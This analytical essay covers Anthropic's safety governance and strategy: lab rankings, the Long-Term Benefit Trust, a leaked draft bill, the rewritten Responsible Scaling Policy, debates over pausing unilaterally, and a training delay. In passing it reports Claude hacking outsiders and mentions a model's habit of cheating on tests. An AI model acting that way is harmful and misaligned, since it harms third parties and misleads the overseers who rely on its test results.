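Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, the website that 80,000 Hours cites in its careers guide. He scored companies in weighted categories, such as risk assessment and security, and combined the results into a single score. Anthropic came first, with well under half of the available points. Stein-Perlman considered Anthropic the best frontier company on safety, but he published a list of things he wanted it to do and questioned whether its main governance safeguard had any power.

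A ranking compares companies with one another, so one must come first even if all are dangerous. Adding up category scores can also hide a fatal weakness. If security counted for a fifth of the total, a company with perfect marks elsewhere and none for security would score 80%, yet anyone who stole its most powerful model could run it without the company's safeguards. A company's lowest mark may therefore matter more than its total for this kind of risk.

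Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks a person's view of Anthropic should depend on how hard they expect the problem to be. If careful operation and sincere concern are enough to make AI safe, Anthropic looks good and could fix its faults. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, whichever company is ahead.

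The ranking is much more useful to a safety researcher with offers from three companies than to an investor deciding whether to fund another frontier company or a legislator deciding how far to trust one.

In 2024 Stein-Perlman questioned a safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. He pointed out that the company had not published the Trust's full terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it. According to the share-listing documents Anthropic filed in October 2026, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders.

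Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. So Stein-Perlman was right to worry, although the people who can override the trustees are insiders rather than outside investors looking for a quick return. That is some comfort to people who trust the founders, but not to those who wanted the Trust as a check on the founders, and the dispute about the frontier is a reason to want one.

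### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026, somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, and it would have overridden a good deal of state law.

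Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He promised changes to the section on state law and said the company was open to discussing the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that officials would probably see inside the company only through an evaluator the company had picked.

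The episode led Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, to ask what Anthropic even was. He listed nine of its actions that seemed to him to conflict with its stated aims, and Amodei answered at length. Mowshowitz gives the list and summarises the exchange.

Four of Calvin's items concern the speed of Anthropic's AI development. The company had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two items concern Anthropic's rules. It had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 to drop its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally, and had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The remaining three are the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second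 place", and a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, an explanation it later walked back.

Amodei said the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them. He then gave his own list, which he said far outweighed Calvin's. Besides the biological safeguards and the support for SB 53, it includes delaying the release of a model called Mythos, clashing with the US Department of War, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

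SB 53 and the leaked draft bill are the easiest items to compare, because both concern regulation. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, while critics accuse the company of lobbying to weaken earlier state bills. SB 53 should count for more than the draft, since it became law and Anthropic is rewriting the draft. Still, the draft shows what the company asked for when it could write the text itself.

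A company can delay a model like Mythos and still accelerate AI research. Withholding the model from customers loses sales and protects the public from misuse, but the company's own researchers can keep using it to build the next one. Calvin says the compliance framework places no binding limits on that use. The share filing, which Anthropic submitted some weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, also seems to weaken the defence that the spending was ordinary business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

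Most of the items on Amodei's list lose Anthropic revenue or political goodwill, while most of those on Calvin's are about how fast the company moves and whether anything constrains it. More items like Amodei's would not answer someone who thinks Anthropic's main harm is speeding up the AI race.

### The money coming back

Early investors from the movement helped fund Anthropic, and the movement may soon receive far larger sums from the company's founders and employees. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). One estimate, made when the company was worth less than it is now, valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, about nine times the total Open Philanthropy had ever directed. Many employees also identify as effective altruists and hold shares. Anthropic has applied to list on the Nasdaq, which would make those shares much easier to sell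 and give away.

The prospect of charities being funded by Anthropic shares alarms some effective altruists. A charity that persuaded governments to halt frontier training would probably reduce the value of the shares that paid for its grants. This could influence the charity's work even if nobody threatens it, since its staff can work out which projects are likely to please donors. Critics expect more of the money to go to technical safety research, which AI companies welcome, than to political campaigns against those companies. Some of it may also go to organisations that evaluate Anthropic.

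Personal ties add to the problem. People who assess AI companies sometimes share houses and go to parties with the companies' staff. The Trust's members have included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Even a trustee without shares can run a charity whose donors own many of them.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that humanists should take over leading the opposition to the AI industry because effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

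One reply is that effective altruists do not share a single interest. They disagree about AI, many of them work on global poverty or animal welfare, and the movement has become more divided since FTX collapsed. Several of the harshest attacks on Anthropic, including the 2025 collection of evidence about the frontier, appeared on effective altruism's own forum. Tallinn is harder for Williams to explain. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his published priorities for grants have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. A critic told him that these ideas were too complicated to put real pressure on companies, and he agreed that the list needed updating. Still, one would not expect an investor protecting his shares to support such measures.

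This reply shows that investors and their friends can oppose the industry, but not that they will do so as often or as forcefully as they would without the money. A donor's influence is hardest to see when it keeps people from proposing projects at all. The listing could reduce the conflict if donors sell their shares before they give, because a grant paid from cash does not shrink when Anthropic's share price falls. Donors who keep most of their wealth in Anthropic and give a little each year would leave their grantees dependent on the company's success for a long time.

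## Whether Anthropic should stop on its own

One of the rule changes on Calvin's list ended what many people had taken for a promise to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and named the safeguards each level needed. If its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards were strong enough.

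The promise was always conditional, because Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR, which developed the idea behind the policy with Karnofsky, had suggested a stricter exception in 2023. A company could continue if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

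On February 24, 2026, Anthropic issued version 3 of the policy, which no longer commits the company to stopping on its own. Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap for safety work, reports on the risks its models pose, and a move towards outside review. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new text. He defended the change the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

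### What the promise did inside the company

Karnofsky writes that he wanted such policies to push companies into building protections, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to spread agreement about the dangers. Getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main aim.

Karnofsky thinks the pressure worked well when Anthropic had a standard it could meet. Level 3 required protection against people using Claude to help make chemical or biological weapons. Blocking jailbreaks for these purposes took work from many departments that had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without something like the policy. He is less happy with the effect on security, because the company concentrated on stopping thieves from copying its model weights and, he worries, neglected duller protections.

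The next levels seemed to require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would become capable enough to trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He also noticed pressure on the company's risk assessments, because a company that must halt whenever it judges a model too dangerous has a reason to avoid that judgment.

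Karnofsky's case against stopping alone depends on what he calls the "grey zone", where a company cannot show that its model is safe and nobody can convince the world that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the grey zone to last a long time. He thinks a company that halted during it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would carry on. He can imagine a future in which pausing alone to sound the alarm is the best choice, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

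People who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because they thought it would stop can accept all this and still feel misled. Karnofsky asks readers to judge the new policy on its merits and not to presume that a change is bad. But a promise is useful to others because it holds even when its maker would rather do something else. The escape clause helps his case only a little, since he admits that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

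Anthropic also dropped the commitment before it was tested, so it is unknown whether the commitment would have forced a halt. METR's suggested wording would at least have made it embarrassing to continue. Karnofsky says he would now tone that wording down.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

By the autumn, Scott Alexander thought that effective altruists and rationalists had settled on the view that careful companies should stop at once. He attacked this view, which he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in "Against SURA", published on October 31. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, under which companies that take the danger of AI seriously must stop whatever their rivals do, their worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and a worried country must restrict AI even if China races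 on. Alexander complains that people who say this have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

He divides the alternatives into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers almost everything else. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C step by step in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Careful companies race ahead and widen their lead over careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. People in the field call this burning the lead, because the careful companies use up their head start on safety work instead of further progress.

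Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail. If it does, he thinks humanity's survival will depend on who is ahead when AI becomes dangerous, and on whether they care enough to use their lead for safety work. A careful company that has already stopped its research will have no lead, and safety researchers who have quit will not be there to do the work. He also thinks that stopping alone makes a global pause less likely. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that countries comply, and a company that stops alone contributes directly only to public awareness.

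According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that nobody can make superintelligence safe under race conditions, that joining such a race is wrong in itself, that racing uses up time safety research needs, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could still be right if all four were false, because the list omits other reasons. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable calls to stop probably help even Plan C, and only extreme ones harm it.

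The belief about resignations is the easiest to check. Coxon's departure is some evidence for it, since the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slowdown the same month. The timing does not prove that he caused the endorsements, but it makes it hard to say that resigning publicly achieves nothing.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that safety measures require money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead of its competitors. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. That weakens the case for stopping today, but it also means careful companies would have to keep their lead for years before they needed it.

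Buterin objects that Plan C is the logic of the race in kinder language, since any company can cast itself as the good one. He appeals to a principle Alexander argued for in the 2010s, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies may not agree to one. Plan C depends heavily on that agreement, because a company that races to the critical point and then cannot get its nearest rivals to pause has only made the danger arrive sooner.

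### A pause that ends if nobody follows

On November 3, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had mostly attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a better version, in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research as well. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and to improving its products. If other companies do not follow, it starts training again.

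Much of Alexander's argument does not apply to this plan. The company stays in business, keeps its safety researchers, and still earns money from the models it has already built. It also has a plan for what happens if the race continues. The main drawback is that the company loses part of its lead while it waits.

Alexander would rather see companies promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to obtain, though it looks easier because no company has to risk going first. A company that stops by itself can define the pause to suit how its own teams work and adjust the definition as others join. Under a conditional pact, it must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about whether its rivals have really stopped or are about to, and how they will respond to its own move. Companies tend not to make large decisions on such evidence.

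Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI each agree to pause if the other does, and OpenAI then cancels its largest training run but keeps improving an existing model. Anthropic would have to decide whether that counted as a pause, and its staff would have a commercial reason to say it did not. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic employees' distrust of their competitors suggests that such an argument could go on for a long time.

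Irving's plan has a milder form of the same problem. A company that has paused must decide how long to wait and how much imitation is enough, and people who want to resume can always find signs that nobody is following. The company can reduce this problem by setting a date and a test for that decision before it pauses. Karnofsky expects rivals to be delighted if Anthropic stops, but neither side of this debate knows how they would react. A two-month pause would be a fairly small sacrifice to find out, provided that Anthropic could withstand the delay.

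### How much lead there is to burn

CA23 doubts that Anthropic could stop on its own. The essay, published on November 29, tries to infer Anthropic's real strategy from its behaviour. In this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then stop, use its lead to do alignment research, and finish the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Finally, it will gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that stops anybody else from building a dangerous system. Amodei rejects this sort of description, saying in his November essay that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

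CA23 acknowledges several points in favour of Anthropic's strategy before criticising it. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other plans for it cover every step. Claude is plainly better behaved in ordinary use than OpenAI's models. Commercial success helps a company influence policy. If the risk of AI pursuing its own aims turns out to be negligible, Anthropic's strategy might even be the best available.

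But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it. That forecast is uncertain, since a single new model can change the ranking of the companies. If it is roughly right, it undermines much of the case for Plan C.

If a company needed, say, one month at the end of a pause to train and test the improved system, a six-month lead would leave five months for research. That would be enough time to try several approaches, discard those that failed and ask outsiders to check the rest, but too little for some of the problems Karnofsky describes. More than nine months of work did not settle whether Claude had become dangerous in one particular way, and securing the weights against a hostile state could take years.

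With a two-month lead, the company would have one month for research, since final training and tests would take the other. In that month, a team might repair a fault it already understood, such as a model's habit of cheating on a certain kind of test, but it could hardly discover and check a new alignment method. If the lead were less than a month, rivals would catch up before the company finished the final training and tests. It could then release a system it had not made safe or let rivals overtake it.

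Using AIs as researchers might improve these figures. If a controllable AI did safety research ten times as fast as people do, a three-week lead would yield 30 weeks of work. This is presumably why a company would want to reach the most capable system it can control before it stops. But people would still have to check the results, especially if they did not fully trust the AI. Rivals would also have AI researchers. If these made a rival five times as fast, it could close a gap in about 18 days that would now take it three months.

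Anthropic can also lose a lead through theft. Until it can protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, it cannot count on any lead over a government determined to steal them.

An agreement would help much more than extra speed. Suppose Anthropic's closest rival is three weeks behind and the next company is five months behind. If the closest rival joins the pause, the time available rises from three weeks to five months, which is more than Anthropic could realistically gain by racing. So even someone who accepts Plan C should want Anthropic to work hard at good relations with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and should worry if anything it does to stay ahead makes them less willing to cooperate.

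The value of stopping also depends on how hard the alignment problem is. If it is easy, a company does not need to use up its lead on safety work. If it would take ten years to solve, a six-month lead is little better than a three-week one. Using up the lead prevents disaster only if the problem takes slightly longer to solve than the race would otherwise allow, and a lead of less than a month covers only a narrow range of such cases.

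### The January delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September call for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

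On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier, after an offering that raised $81 billion. The company is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

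The delay looks a little like Irving's pause, since Anthropic stopped something on its own and moved people to alignment. But it did not stop its capabilities research, and whether it extends the delay depends on its own progress, not on what its rivals do. The delay is therefore little evidence of whether rivals would follow a real halt.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reports a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay, though he thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and whatever Anthropic's researchers discover by January can go into the new model.

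If CA23 is right about the lead, Anthropic would have lost first place by halting completely for six weeks, but not by losing two or three days. The announcement is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would let a rival overtake it for safety. It is better evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, although Anthropic's leaders also decide when the delay ends. The delay's value may depend more on what those 100 or more employees achieve than on the number of days lost.

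Amodei also committed Anthropic to a waiting period, which may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland views it more favourably. If Anthropic kept to the rule while AI was taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effects add up because the waiting period applies to every new frontier model. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The same model predicts that this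 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that developers can make it safe. He says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. They would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Their proposal therefore includes a plan for a race that continues, which Alexander says the advocates of stopping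 lack.

How much Anthropic would lose by stopping also depends on what it needs its lead for. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could try to raise its rivals' standards from second place without also encouraging them to race. Anthropic would need to be ahead if it planned to use up its lead by slowing down later. But if that lead is shorter than a month, Anthropic would give up little by pausing for a few weeks to see who follows.
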